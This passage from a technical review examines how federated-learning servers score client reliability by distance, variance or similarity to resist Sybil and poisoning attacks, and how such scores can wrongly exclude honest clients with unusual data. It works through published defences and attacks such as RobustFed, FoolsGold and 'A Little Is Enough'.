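where $D_k$ is the client's distance from the current consensus, summed over parameters. A client that accounts for 1% of the total distance scores 4.6, and one that accounts for half scores 0.69. After the scores settle, the server multiplies each client's update by its reliability and its share of the data. The published formula doesn't rescale these products to sum to one. Ten equally distant clients with equal datasets would have a combined weight of 2.3, so a working implementation has to normalise them.

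A logarithm works well against one outlier, which accounts for nearly all the distance and so scores close to zero, but much less well against several. Three equally distant Sybils can each account for at most a third of the total, so their scores never fall below $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If seven honest clients nearly agree on one value and three Sybils agree on another at distance $D$, the procedure settles about 17% of the way to the Sybils' value, compared with 30% for the plain mean. This proportion doesn't depend on $D$, so the Sybils can still move the consensus as far as they like by increasing $D$.

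Tahmasebian and colleagues found a second problem in their experiments. When attackers trained on flipped labels, the procedure gave them higher reliability than the honest clients. They suggest this happened because the attackers' outlying gradients dominated the average, which then lay close to those gradients. Two modified versions are meant to correct this. RobustFed+ excludes every client whose reliability is more than one standard deviation above or below the median. RobustFed-t also judges clients on statistics from earlier rounds, such as the median and average of the parameters.

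The results below are for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The same ten clients take part in every round, and three of them are malicious. Guessing would achieve ten per cent accuracy.

| Method | No attack | Random noise added to updates | Noise added to images | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.15% | 10.00% | 89.25% | 79.05% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.95% | 89.20% | 89.20% | 77.58% |
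| Krum | 87.79% | 87.66% | 84.78% | 10.00% |
| RobustFed | 91.05% | 81.25% | 84.09% | 14.55% |
| RobustFed+ | 91.05% | 90.62% | 87.74% | 80.38% |
| RobustFed-t | 91.07% | 84.59% | 89.00% | 83.52% |

Under label flipping, accuracy was 79% without any defence and under 15% with the basic credibility score. The repaired versions outperformed FedAvg by only 1 to 4.5 percentage points. All the clients had similar data, which is the easiest setting for a distance score.

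Ebron, Zhang and Yang (2023), in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, propose a related method called FedTruth. Distance-based detection normally needs a trusted update for comparison, and FedTruth estimates one from the submissions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, set out the steps. The server divides each client's distance by the total to get a share $p_k$, applies a decreasing function $g$, and rescales the results so that the weights sum to one:

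$$a_k = \frac{g(p_k)}{\sum_i g(p_i)}.$$

It then computes the weighted average of the updates and repeats. Zhang and colleagues suggest $g(p)=1/p$ or $g(p)=-\log p$, and allow Euclidean distance, the angle between updates, or a combination of both.

FedTruth's experiments use $1/p$ and Euclidean distance. Each weight is then proportional to one over the client's distance, which is the same calculation as Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median. This configuration therefore has the geometric median's resistance to corruption of up to half the total weight. With seven honest clients and three Sybils, the consensus would stay with the honest clients. A small change in the scoring function thus determines whether a minority of Sybils can pull the consensus away.

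A server can also score clients without any consensus. Meir and colleagues use each worker's average squared distance from all the others. If $f_i$ is worker $i$'s fault level and $\mu$ is the average fault level, the expected value of this distance is

$$f_i+\mu-2\langle b_i,b\rangle,$$

where $b_i$ is the worker's systematic error and $b$ is the average systematic error. When errors have no common direction, the last term vanishes and the ranking by distance matches the ranking by fault. In the worst case, the method is sure to separate a good worker, with below-average fault, from a bad one only if the bad worker's fault is more than nine times the average. Meir and colleagues call their result the Anna Karenina principle, because good workers resemble one another and each bad worker is bad in its own way. Sybils needn't be. If they all err in the same direction, the last term lowers their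 average distance and makes them look more competent than they are.

### Remembering past rounds

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-Credit*, carry a credibility value $\tau_k$ for each client from one round to the next. Every client starts at 1. In each round, the server averages the submitted models before scoring them, so a client's first model enters the average before the server has scored it. The score is the cosine similarity between the client's model and the new global model, calculated separately for each layer and then averaged.

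The server next combines the new score with the old credibility by exponential decay. A parameter $\beta$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how quickly past behaviour loses importance. In the usual form of such an average, this value would give the latest score a tenth of the weight. Finally, the server subtracts the lowest credibility from everyone's:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k-\min_i\tau_i.$$

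Subtracting the lowest value helps because the score compares whole models, whose cosine similarities may differ only slightly. For four clients, values of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.30 become 0.65, 0.64, 0.63 and 0, which removes the outlier and leaves the others almost equal. But values of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 become 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The first client then has half the total credibility and the last has none, although no client is behaving unusually.

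The weight of client $k$ in round $r$ mixes credibility with an equal share:

$$\text{weight}_k = \frac{1-a_r}{n}+a_r\frac{\tau_k}{\sum_i\tau_i},\qquad a_r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r+1)/0.8}}.$$

The method is meant to treat clients equally at first and rely more on credibility as evidence accumulates. But with the published settings, $a_r$ is already 0.92 in round 1 and above 0.99 from round 3, so the equal treatment hardly lasts.

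In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested Fed-Credit with ten clients. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and four clients flipping labels, it reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for FedAvg and 49.5% for the coordinate-wise median. In the abstract, they claim improvements of 19.5% and 14.5% over the state of the art for two kinds of label flipping, but Multi-Krum was only 4.5 and 4.2 percentage points behind in the same experiments. Without an attack, Fed-Credit scored 67.7% and FedAvg 68.6%, so the subtraction did little harm on average. Fed-Credit also takes little computation, since the work grows in proportion to the number of clients.

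### Making the spread small

Xu and Shu (2024), in *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning*, work with the spread across clients. Their method, MinVar, doesn't score anyone separately. It searches for the set of weights $h_1,\dots,h_n$ that makes the weighted updates as similar as possible:

$$\min_h\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big\lVert h_ku_k-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_iu_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

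where $u_k$ is client $k$'s update, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the last term discourages the server from giving everything to one client. The server solves this problem afresh in every round. To save time, it can use a random 10% of the parameters, which gave nearly the same weights in the experiments.

Xu and Shu argue that attackers find it easier to hide when honest updates are widely spread, because a malicious update can then be nearer to the mean than some honest ones. However, making weighted updates similar isn't the same as giving distant clients low weight. Without the last term, the objective equals

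$$\sum_k h_k^2\lVert u_k\rVert^2-\frac1n\Big\lVert\sum_k h_ku_k\Big\rVert^2,$$

which mainly penalises large updates. If the five numbers in the earlier example are updates, the best weights are inversely proportional to them. The newcomer at 3.0 gets 7.7%, the combined update is 1.15, and the client at 0.9 gets more weight than the two at 1.0. If the newcomer instead submitted 0.01, it would get 96% of the weight and almost stop the training. The term with $\lambda$ reduces this effect by pulling the weights towards equality, but it also protects distant attackers.

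The 2024 tests used attacks that suit the method. The attackers pooled their genuine updates, calculated the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, and all submitted the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations. When that number was large, MinVar gave them almost no weight and kept accuracy near the attack-free levels of about 95% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. With a single attacker on MNIST, it beat Bulyan, a defence that combines Krum with trimming, by up to 56%. It was less effective when the attackers moved only one or two standard deviations from the mean, especially when they made up nine of 20 clients or seven of 15. Xu and Shu consider this a minor concern because the system still trained successfully.

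### Soft weights and exclusion

Xu and Shu prefer reducing a client's weight to excluding it, because an honest but unusual client can then still contribute. *FedDLAD*, a 2025 framework for resisting backdoors, describes the two errors that arise when a server divides clients into trusted and untrusted groups. Attackers in the trusted group damage the model, and honest clients in the untrusted group lose their influence on it.

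An attacker can also exploit a hard threshold by staying just inside it. Suppose the server in the one-parameter example excludes any client more than 1 away from the median and weights the rest equally. It excludes the newcomer at 3.0, and the result is exactly 1.0. But a newcomer at 1.9 gets a fifth of the weight and moves the result to 1.18. With the soft score, the same newcomer would move it only to 1.004.

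Soft weights have the opposite weakness, which matters more against Sybils, because many small weights can add up to a large one. Suppose the server measures distance from the previous global model, which also has the value 1.0, so that newcomers can't affect the reference during the round. A thousand Sybils that submit 3.0 would each have a credibility of only 0.249, but together they would have 45% of the weight and move the result to 1.91. Excluding them would reduce their combined weight to zero, regardless of their number.

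A soft rule's benefit to unusual honest clients depends on its formula. The inverse-square score gave the newcomer at 3.0 only 0.08% of the weight, which effectively excludes it. A logarithmic score gives more weight to outliers, but also to groups of attackers.

RobustFed+ combines the two approaches by removing clients with extreme scores and then weighting the rest by reliability. Its cutoff of one standard deviation from the median is strict, because about a third of clients would fall outside it even without an attack if reliability scores were normally distributed. Removing such clients did almost no harm in the 2021 tests because the remaining clients had similar data. The rule works well against a minority of Sybils that all get the same score if the honest clients also share a score, because the Sybils are then always more than one standard deviation from the median.

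### From malicious clients to new Sybils

These schemes are meant to defend against malicious clients in general, and none of their tests included Sybils that join during training. Nguyen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Xu and Shu all used fixed groups that contained the attackers from the beginning. RobustFed's second set of tests came closer, because the server drew ten clients per round from a pool of 100, 30 of them malicious. The server therefore had to score some clients with no history, and RobustFed-t used the median and average parameters from the previous round in place of that history. Under label flipping, RobustFed-t reached 78% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, while FedAvg fell to 10%. But the pool never grew, and the experiment didn't separately measure how well the server judged first-time clients.

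Malecki, Paik and colleagues (2021), in *Simeon*, apply a similar idea, iterative filtering, to federated learning among participants who don't trust one another. Direct experiments on Sybils exist for other kinds of defence, including the tests of FoolsGold by Tertulino and colleagues. Credibility scoring of new Sybils is therefore an extension of tested methods to a case that their experiments don't cover, and it depends on four premises:

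1. *Poisoned models lie far from the consensus.* Otherwise, the score gives attackers high credibility, as RobustFed's did when they flipped labels.
2. *Honest newcomers lie near the consensus.* Fung and colleagues give a reason for doubt when they point out that honest updates come from a random process and vary a great deal.
3. *The consensus reflects the honest clients.* A distance is informative only if the reference point is sound.
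4. *Excluding an identity costs the attacker its influence.* This requires that the attacker can't simply register another identity and try again.

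## Honest new clients whose models differ

An honest new client's model can be far from the consensus model. If the reference point doesn't depend on the client's submission, the client's expected variance is the sum of two parts. One is $\lVert a_k\rVert^2/d$, where $a_k$ is a difference that would reappear if the client trained again. The other is due to chance. Either part can be large for an honest client.

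### Where honest divergence comes from

Non-IID data is the main cause of lasting differences between honest clients' models. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) separately bound how much a client's gradient varies between batches and how much average gradients differ between clients. Larger batches reduce the first but not the second, so a client with unusual data will still have an unusual average gradient.

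A small dataset adds to both the lasting difference and the chance variation. A few dozen records rarely represent the population they come from, and because the client trains on the same records every round, the sampling error repeats and looks like a lasting difference. Random batches add chance variation.

An honest client's model can also differ because it arrives late. A phone that takes three rounds to return its model started training from $w_{t-3}$, so its distance from the current consensus includes the changes to the shared model since then. The server can correct for this by recording which version it sent and comparing updates instead of models. But the phone's update may still differ from the others because it corrects errors that other clients have already fixed.

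Some clients also add noise on purpose. Differential privacy is a technique that hides individual records by adding random noise to what a client sends. In the version that Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) study in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale

$$\lambda_k = \frac{2D_{\max}T}{n_k\,\epsilon},$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest parameter change in the round, $T$ the number of rounds, $n_k$ the client's number of examples and $\epsilon$ its privacy budget. A smaller budget means more privacy and more noise. The noise adds $2\lambda_k^2$ to a client's expected variance, so a client with a tenth of the data adds a hundred times as much.

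Jiang and colleagues' Sybils exploit this by using a budget of 0.3 while honest clients use 8. By the formula, a Sybil with 600 examples adds as much noise as an honest client with about 22. The server can't tell them apart by the amount of noise, and it can't check how many examples either has.

### Why a first submission is weak evidence

Suppose a newcomer's variance is 5. All of it might come from chance, or 4 might come from a lasting difference and 1 from chance. The server can determine only the total from the first submission.

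A second submission helps distinguish the two cases. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the client's deviations in two rounds with independent chance components, the expected value of $\delta_1\cdot\delta_2/d$ is $\lVert a_k\rVert^2/d$, which is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. Averaging the deviations over more rounds shrinks the chance component. After ten rounds, the mean square of the average deviation would be about 0.5 in the first case and 4.1 in the second. A probation period for newcomers would give the server time to collect this evidence. However, the server would still learn only that the difference lasts, which is true of both a hospital with unusual patients and a Sybil that pushes the model in one direction.

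Fung and colleagues object to outlier detection on similar grounds, arguing that the server can't assume an erratic update is malicious. One client's data may not represent the overall task, so an honest update can point away from the shared goal. The direction of a client's updates also changes between iterations because each update is computed from only a small batch, and the server can't trust clients to use the batch size it requested.

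Their experiments with Multi-Krum support the objection. Each honest client held a single class, and the researchers gave Multi-Krum the exact number of Sybils, which a real server wouldn't know. Multi-Krum still removed honest clients, whose updates varied more than the Sybils'.

In a simplified case, ten honest clients submit updates of length $r$ in perpendicular directions, and two Sybils submit identical updates of the same length in another perpendicular direction. With 12 clients and $f=2$, Krum adds up each client's squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours. The squared distance between any two different updates is $2r^2$, so an honest client scores $16r^2$. A Sybil scores only $14r^2$ because its distance to the other Sybil is zero. Multi-Krum therefore discards two honest clients and keeps both Sybils. If the directions correspond to separate parameters, the coordinate-wise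 median is zero everywhere, so all 12 clients have the same variance around it and variance can't identify the Sybils either.

FoolsGold penalises clients for being similar rather than different, but it can also harm honest clients. Fung and colleagues added a "pardoning" step that reduces the penalty for honest clients that resemble a Sybil. FoolsGold still wrongly penalised an honest client in a test on network-traffic data with a single attacker.

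### A hospital with rare patients

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with four parameters to predict how many litres of oxygen per minute a patient needs. One parameter adjusts the prediction for patients with a rare lung disease. The nine established hospitals have no such patients, so their training never changes this parameter from its starting value of 0. The tenth hospital has just joined and treats many. In its data, these patients need 4 litres per minute more than other patients.

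On the other three parameters, all ten hospitals typically differ from the consensus by about 0.1. An established hospital's variance is then about $0.03/4 = 0.0075$, and the newcomer's is about $16.03/4 \approx 4.0$, more than 500 times as high. The server excludes the newcomer, and the shared model predicts 4 litres too little for every patient with the disease. Training also misses the newcomer's data on its other patients, which could have improved the model.

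Plain averaging would have learned the adjustment. It moves the parameter to only 0.4 in the first round, but the other nine hospitals have no data that would pull it back. If the new hospital's training reaches 4 each time, the shared value after $t$ rounds is $4(1-0.9^t)$, or 2.6 after ten rounds and 3.5 after twenty. The new hospital's model also gets closer to the consensus as the others receive what it has learned. Exclusion prevents this, so the model is just as far from the consensus in the next round and the server excludes it again.

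Average accuracy over all patients would barely reveal the loss, because if 1% of patients have the disease, failing on every one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. An attacker who wanted the global model to give these patients the wrong amount of oxygen could submit a model with exactly the same variance as the hospital's.

### How much robust rules lose in practice

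In a 2020 study, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, none of them malicious, and measured its test accuracy. The data were imbalanced, with each digit having only a fraction of the previous digit's examples.

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
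| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models that scored below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits. They illustrate the cause with clients that alternately hold the values $+1$ and $-1$. The true average is about 0, but Krum and both medians return $+1$ or $-1$, because no single client represents the whole group.

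Centred clipping also measures distance from a reference point, but it excludes nobody. If a client's update lies beyond a set radius, the server shortens its deviation to that radius and still includes it in the average. In the hospital example, a clipped contribution would still move the rare-disease parameter in the right direction. However, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that clipping's performance can fall substantially when clients have non-IID data and some of them are attackers.

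*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of false exclusion. The paper's server rejects an update if it harms accuracy on 1,000 held-out images far more than the other updates do, or if its direction or length differs too much from the coordinate-wise median. An update of normal length passes the second test only if its cosine similarity to the median is at least 0.1, so the server rejects one perpendicular to the median.

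In tests with 50 clients on MNIST, lower values of a parameter $\alpha$ spread the digits less evenly across clients. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and without an attack, the server kept 89.9% of honest submissions, and accuracy was 98.45%, compared with 98.58% for FedAvg. At $\alpha = 0.1$, with a fifth of the clients flipping labels, the server kept only 76.9% of honest submissions, and accuracy was 95.25%. A version that used trust scores as weights, without excluding or trimming anything, reached 96.43% despite accepting every malicious submission.

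These accuracy losses are small, probably because other clients could supply the digits that the rejected clients held. The hospital's data wouldn't be replaceable in this way. An average rejection rate also doesn't show whether the server rejects the same clients round after round. Shrestha and Joshi assume authenticated identities and don't study Sybil attacks, so the results measure only the harm to honest clients.

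*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which honest clients a server rejects. In the form of federated learning it studies, clients send larger updates when the shared model works badly on their data, so that the model improves for them. H-nobs, an earlier defence that filters updates by length, rejected 22% to 36% of submissions from the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses, averaged over seven attacks. Under the worst attack for each dataset, it rejected 70% to 92%. A filter of this kind is most likely to reject the clients that the larger updates are meant to help.

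A server that expects too many attackers can also reject honest clients. FUSE, the defence that Sun and colleagues propose, normally rejects as many submissions as the server expects attackers. On MNIST, they kept the expected number at four while reducing the actual number from four to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, but the extra rejected submissions came from honest clients. In the worst case, the share of honest clients' fairness weighting that survived screening dropped from 84% to 61%.

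Excluding honest updates doesn't always reduce performance. Without an attack, Krum scored 72.7% on a news-classification task, below the undefended system's 81.5%, but it scored 78.5% on a set of handwritten letters and digits, where the undefended system scored 63.8%. The enlarged honest updates may have destabilised training on the handwriting task, and Krum would have removed some of them.

*TinyGuard* (2026) provides some evidence that non-IID data need not make detection harder. In its test on MNIST, 80% of the clients it flagged were attackers at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 81% at $\alpha = 0.1$, so about one flagged client in five was honest in both settings. However, the attackers reversed their updates, which makes them unusually easy to identify.

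### Checking models against data

One way to protect unusual clients is to test whether their models work. Zhai, Ren and colleagues (2021) do this with BRCA, which they introduce in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Credibility Assessment on Non-IID Data*. Before training, each client gives the server a sample of its private data. The server then computes

$$r_k = \beta e_k + (1-\beta) f_k.$$

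The anomaly score $e_k$ comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal inputs and reconstructs abnormal ones poorly. The autoencoder's input is the last convolutional layer of the client's model. The verification score $f_k$ is high if the client's model has a low loss on the client's own sample. The hospital in the example could therefore get a good verification score despite its distance from the consensus.

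The server sets every credibility score below the mean to zero, which is a harsh rule when nobody is attacking. Both scores fall exponentially as a client's error rises, so a few clients with very low errors raise the mean. If honest clients' errors were normally distributed, well over half of the clients would score below the mean.

In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments, where two of the ten clients were attackers, BRCA was much more accurate than Krum on non-IID data. When each client had two classes and the attackers sent constant values, BRCA reached 61.9% accuracy and Krum 20.7%. But BRCA also trains the shared model directly on samples that clients share. Zhai and colleagues report that this step added 13.6 percentage points in the two-class setting and 35.1 points when each client had only one class. Subtracting these gains leaves 48.3% and 17.8%, exactly the accuracies of an earlier anomaly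 detector without a verification step. BRCA's improvement over that detector therefore seems to have come from the extra training rather than from better credibility scores.

BRCA assumes that clients are willing to share private data, which federated learning is meant to avoid, although sharing 1% of it was enough in the experiments. It also assumes that attackers share honest samples. A Sybil that trains on flipped labels could share a sample with the same flipped labels, and its model would pass verification. The experiments didn't test this because the attackers tampered with their models, not their data.

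Jiang and colleagues' defence relies on losses that clients report. The server starts searching for Sybils when the shared model improves more slowly than expected. It splits the clients into two halves, averages the models in each, and asks randomly chosen clients to measure the loss of both averages. It keeps searching in the half with the higher loss until at most a tenth of the clients remain, and excludes those clients for that round.

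On MNIST with 20 Sybils among 100 clients, the attack raised the error rate from 3% to 85% under the trimmed mean and to 14% under Krum, while the new defence kept it at 3%. This result is surprising because the published procedure excludes at most ten clients per round, which should leave at least half of the Sybils in the average. A block of ten clients contains two Sybils on average, so many of those excluded would be honest. Jiang and colleagues accept that the server may discard some honest updates for a few rounds. The defence also relies on clients to report their losses truthfully, which Sybils have no reason to do.

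The server can use its own data instead of trusting clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) groups clients by loss and requires only an honest server with a trustworthy dataset and one honest client. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) combines filtering with training on a server dataset that may be small and unlike the clients' data. But if the server has no records of patients with the rare lung disease, it can't tell from its data that the new hospital's model is better for them.

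### Averaging before filtering

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a solution. The server randomly divides the submissions into buckets of size $s$, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. They prove that this reduces the expected squared distance between honest submissions by a factor of $s$. But the share of malicious inputs can rise by the same factor, because one attacker is enough to corrupt a bucket.

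For example, if ten of 100 clients are Sybils, buckets of two produce 50 averages, of which about 19% contain a Sybil. With buckets of five, the expected share rises to about 42%, and in the worst case it is half, which is the median's limit. Bucketing therefore depends on attackers being a small minority. The server also gets one variance per bucket instead of one per client, so excluding a bucket removes every honest client in it.

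*Fixing by Mixing* points out that even without attackers, bucketing can't guarantee that inputs become more similar in every round, since clients with similar data may land in the same bucket by chance. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each submission with the average of the $n-f$ submissions closest to it, including itself. In the paper's experiments, this method gave consistently lower errors. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing defences, includes it as a step to run before a robust rule.

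Neither method helps much when a client is the only one of its kind. In the hospital example with $f=1$, mixing averages the newcomer's adjustment of 4 with eight zeros, which gives 0.44. The other nine hospitals mix only with each other and stay at 0. Even a plain average of the mixed models would be 0.044, a ninth of its value without mixing. Bucketing would preserve the plain average, but a median over the buckets would still be 0 because most of them wouldn't contain the new hospital.

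### Comparing clients with similar data

A server can also cluster clients by data type and measure each client's distance from the consensus of its own cluster. A hospital that treats many patients with the rare disease would then be close to the consensus if other such hospitals had joined. This method assumes that the clusters reflect real differences in data and that each has an honest majority. If the hospital is alone in its cluster, its model is the consensus, so its variance is zero whether or not it is honest.

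The server also has to decide which clusters to trust. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that treats the largest cluster as benign, which would exclude the rare-disease hospitals as a group. FLARE's own system keeps partly trusted clients at a reduced weight and updates their reputations over many rounds. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients sending random noise, it reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% without this soft exclusion. It still excludes clients with very low reputations, and it deducts three times as much for suspicious behaviour as it adds for good behaviour, so an honest client that often looks unusual can lose its influence. Accepting small clusters would protect such clients, but a group of Sybils with nearly identical models would also form a small cluster, probably a tighter one than the hospitals would.

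## Fake clients whose models stay close to the consensus

A variance score can catch a Sybil only if its model lies further from the consensus than honest models do. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious damage while staying within the range of differences between honest models, by shifting many parameters slightly, always in the same direction. According to the paper, earlier work on attacks and defences had assumed that an attacker must make large changes to do real harm.

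### Harm within the normal spread

Baruch and colleagues trained image classifiers with 51 workers (clients) whose data came from a single distribution. To find out how large a shift has to be, they first shifted each of every worker's parameters by a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of that parameter across honest workers. An honest worker's value for each parameter is typically about $\sigma$ from the average, so the size of the shift also determines how a submission's variance compares with an honest worker's.

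| Shift in every parameter | Variance (honest worker = 1) | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.25 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| $1\sigma$ | 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| $1.5\sigma$ | 2.25 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a shift with only a quarter of the normal variance cut accuracy by more than half.

No attacker controls every worker, so Baruch and colleagues also tested an attack in which only a fifth of the workers shifted their models by $1\sigma$. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging lost 28% of its attack-free accuracy, and all three defences lost more: the trimmed mean 45%, Bulyan 52% and Krum 66%. Plain averaging dilutes the shift with honest models, but Krum outputs a single model and tends to choose a shifted one. This is because a model shifted by $\sigma$ is about as far from an honest model as another honest model is, and the attackers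 again submitted identical models, which are at distance zero from one another.

Inverse-variance weights also give Sybils extra influence when they stay close to the consensus. Suppose 12 Sybils among 51 clients shift their models by $0.5\sigma$, and the server measures distance from the honest average. Each Sybil has a quarter of an honest client's variance and so four times the credibility. Together they get 55% of the weight instead of 24%. If the server then rescores everyone around the new average, as truth discovery does, the third average is 99% of the way from the honest average to the Sybils' model. The server can remove this advantage by raising any variance below the normal honest level to that level.

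### What limits the damage

A distance threshold limits what Sybils can do in one round. Let $R$ be the largest distance at which a client keeps its full weight, and $\alpha$ the Sybils' share of the weight. If the consensus is close to the honest average, the Sybils can move the result by at most $\alpha R$. The server can't set $R$ much below a typical honest client's distance, $\sigma\sqrt d$, without excluding many honest clients. With $R$ near that distance, the Sybils can move the result by at most roughly $\alpha\sigma\sqrt d$ per round, whereas they can move an undefended average by any amount.

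Small shifts can accumulate, though. Suppose that honest training removes a fraction $\rho$ of the shared model's error in each round, while the Sybils add $\alpha R$ in the same direction. The error then follows

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,x_t+\alpha R$$

and settles at $\alpha R/\rho$. In the MNIST test by Baruch and colleagues, 12 workers shifted their parameters by $1.5\sigma$, which moved the plain average by $0.36\sigma$ in each round. If honest training corrected a tenth of the error per round, the total would reach $3.6\sigma$. The actual effect on accuracy under plain averaging was minor, which suggests that the honest workers corrected the error faster than that.

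Sybils can move further from the consensus undetected when honest clients disagree. Baruch and colleagues give this as the reason their attack did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, an easy task on which workers quickly agree. Non-IID data increase the disagreement further. In the earlier hospital example, the newcomer with rare patients had a variance of about 4.0, compared with 0.0075 for the others. A server that raised its threshold enough to admit this hospital would let every Sybil submit a model 23 times as far from the consensus as an ordinary hospital's.

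### Backdoors and flipped labels

Attackers who want one specific error can stay even closer to the consensus. In a backdoor test by Baruch and colleagues, 12 of the 51 workers tried to make the model give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image. They kept every parameter within $0.2\sigma$ of the average, so their variance was at most 4% of an honest worker's.

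| Rule | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |

A server that ranked these workers by variance would have trusted the attackers most. Plain averaging resisted the attack better here, but a larger shift on MNIST gave the backdoor a 100% success rate against it. The effect of a backdoor also accumulates, because honest clients have no images with the attacker's pattern. Their training therefore does little to correct the error, and $\rho$ is close to zero.

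Label flipping can leave a client's distance from the consensus almost unchanged for a different reason. In a one-layer digit classifier, each digit has its own set of weights, so relabelling 1s as 7s changes the update only in the weights for those two digits. Suppose the untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1 and all digits have the same average image. If a Sybil has equal numbers of each digit and relabels its 1s as 7s, the squared distance between its update and the honest average is $2\times0.1^2 = 0.02$, in units set by the image and the step size. For an honest client that has only 3s, it is $0.9^2+9\times0.1^2 = 0.9$, which is 45 times as much.

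If all honest clients had balanced data, the server might still detect a difference of 0.02. Fung and colleagues found that updates from Sybils with only 10% poisoned data were visibly distinct from honest ones when summed over all of training, even though all the honest clients had similar data. Label flipping is therefore hardest to detect by distance when honest data are non-IID.

Carefully constructed updates still work against robust aggregation rules in more recent tests. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), an attack aimed at the trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate on Fashion-MNIST from 21% to 47%.

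In the 2019 attacks, however, all the malicious workers submitted exactly the same model, so a server that checked for duplicates would have detected them immediately.

### FoolsGold: similarity as the warning sign

FoolsGold, the defence by Fung and colleagues, assumes that Sybils with a common goal resemble one another more than honest clients do. In each round, the server calculates a weight for every client in five steps:

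1. Add up client $i$'s updates over all rounds so far to get its history, $H_i$.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories, and record each client's highest value, $v_i$.
3. Pardon clients that merely resemble a more suspicious one. If $v_j > v_i$, multiply $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. Set $a_i = 1-\max_j c_{ij}$, then divide all these values by the largest, so that at least one client scores 1.
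5. Replace $a_i$ with $\kappa\left[\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}+0.5\right]$, and cut the result off at 0 and 1.

The server multiplies each client's update by its final weight and adds the results to the shared model. With $\kappa = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a client loses all its weight if its similarity after pardoning and rescaling is above about 0.62, and keeps its full weight below about 0.38. Clones are rarely perfectly similar, so without the upper cutoff they would keep small weights, and a thousand of these would add up.

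Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other. Honest client A has data on the class the Sybils are attacking, so its similarity to them is 0.7. Honest client B has a similarity of 0.1 to A and less to the Sybils. Pardoning reduces A's similarity to the Sybils from 0.7 to $0.7\times0.7/0.98 = 0.5$, which gives A a weight of 0.53 instead of the zero it would get without pardoning. B keeps its full weight, and both Sybils get none.

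Cosine similarity has an advantage over Euclidean distance here. A Sybil can increase the Euclidean distance between its update and another's just by rescaling its own, but to lower their cosine similarity it has to change the update's direction, which weakens the attack. The server can also compare only the parameters that most influence the model's output, so that Sybils can't disguise themselves by altering the rest.

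In the 2020 tests, ten honest clients each held one MNIST digit. FoolsGold resisted label flipping and backdoors by up to nine Sybils, while the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all failed as the number of Sybils grew. It also stopped 990 Sybils that attacked ten honest clients. FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, because each extra Sybil adds another matching update. When Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded on either MNIST or a set of face photographs. Most of the experiments compared only the current round's updates, so the method can in principle judge newcomers on their first submission.

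FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, which has no other fake client sending similar updates. In 2018, Fung and colleagues tested it against a single client planting a backdoor, and the attack failed. However, accuracy fell below 80% because FoolsGold had penalised honest clients and the model often failed to recognise 7s.

Sybils that know how FoolsGold works can also make their updates look different from one another. In one test, pairs of Sybils added opposite perturbations to their updates, which made the updates less similar but cancelled out when the server summed them. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters, and failed when it compared only the most influential 10% or fewer. When the server compared only about 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders too. The method identifies influential parameters only in a model's output layer, so it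 is harder to apply to deep networks.

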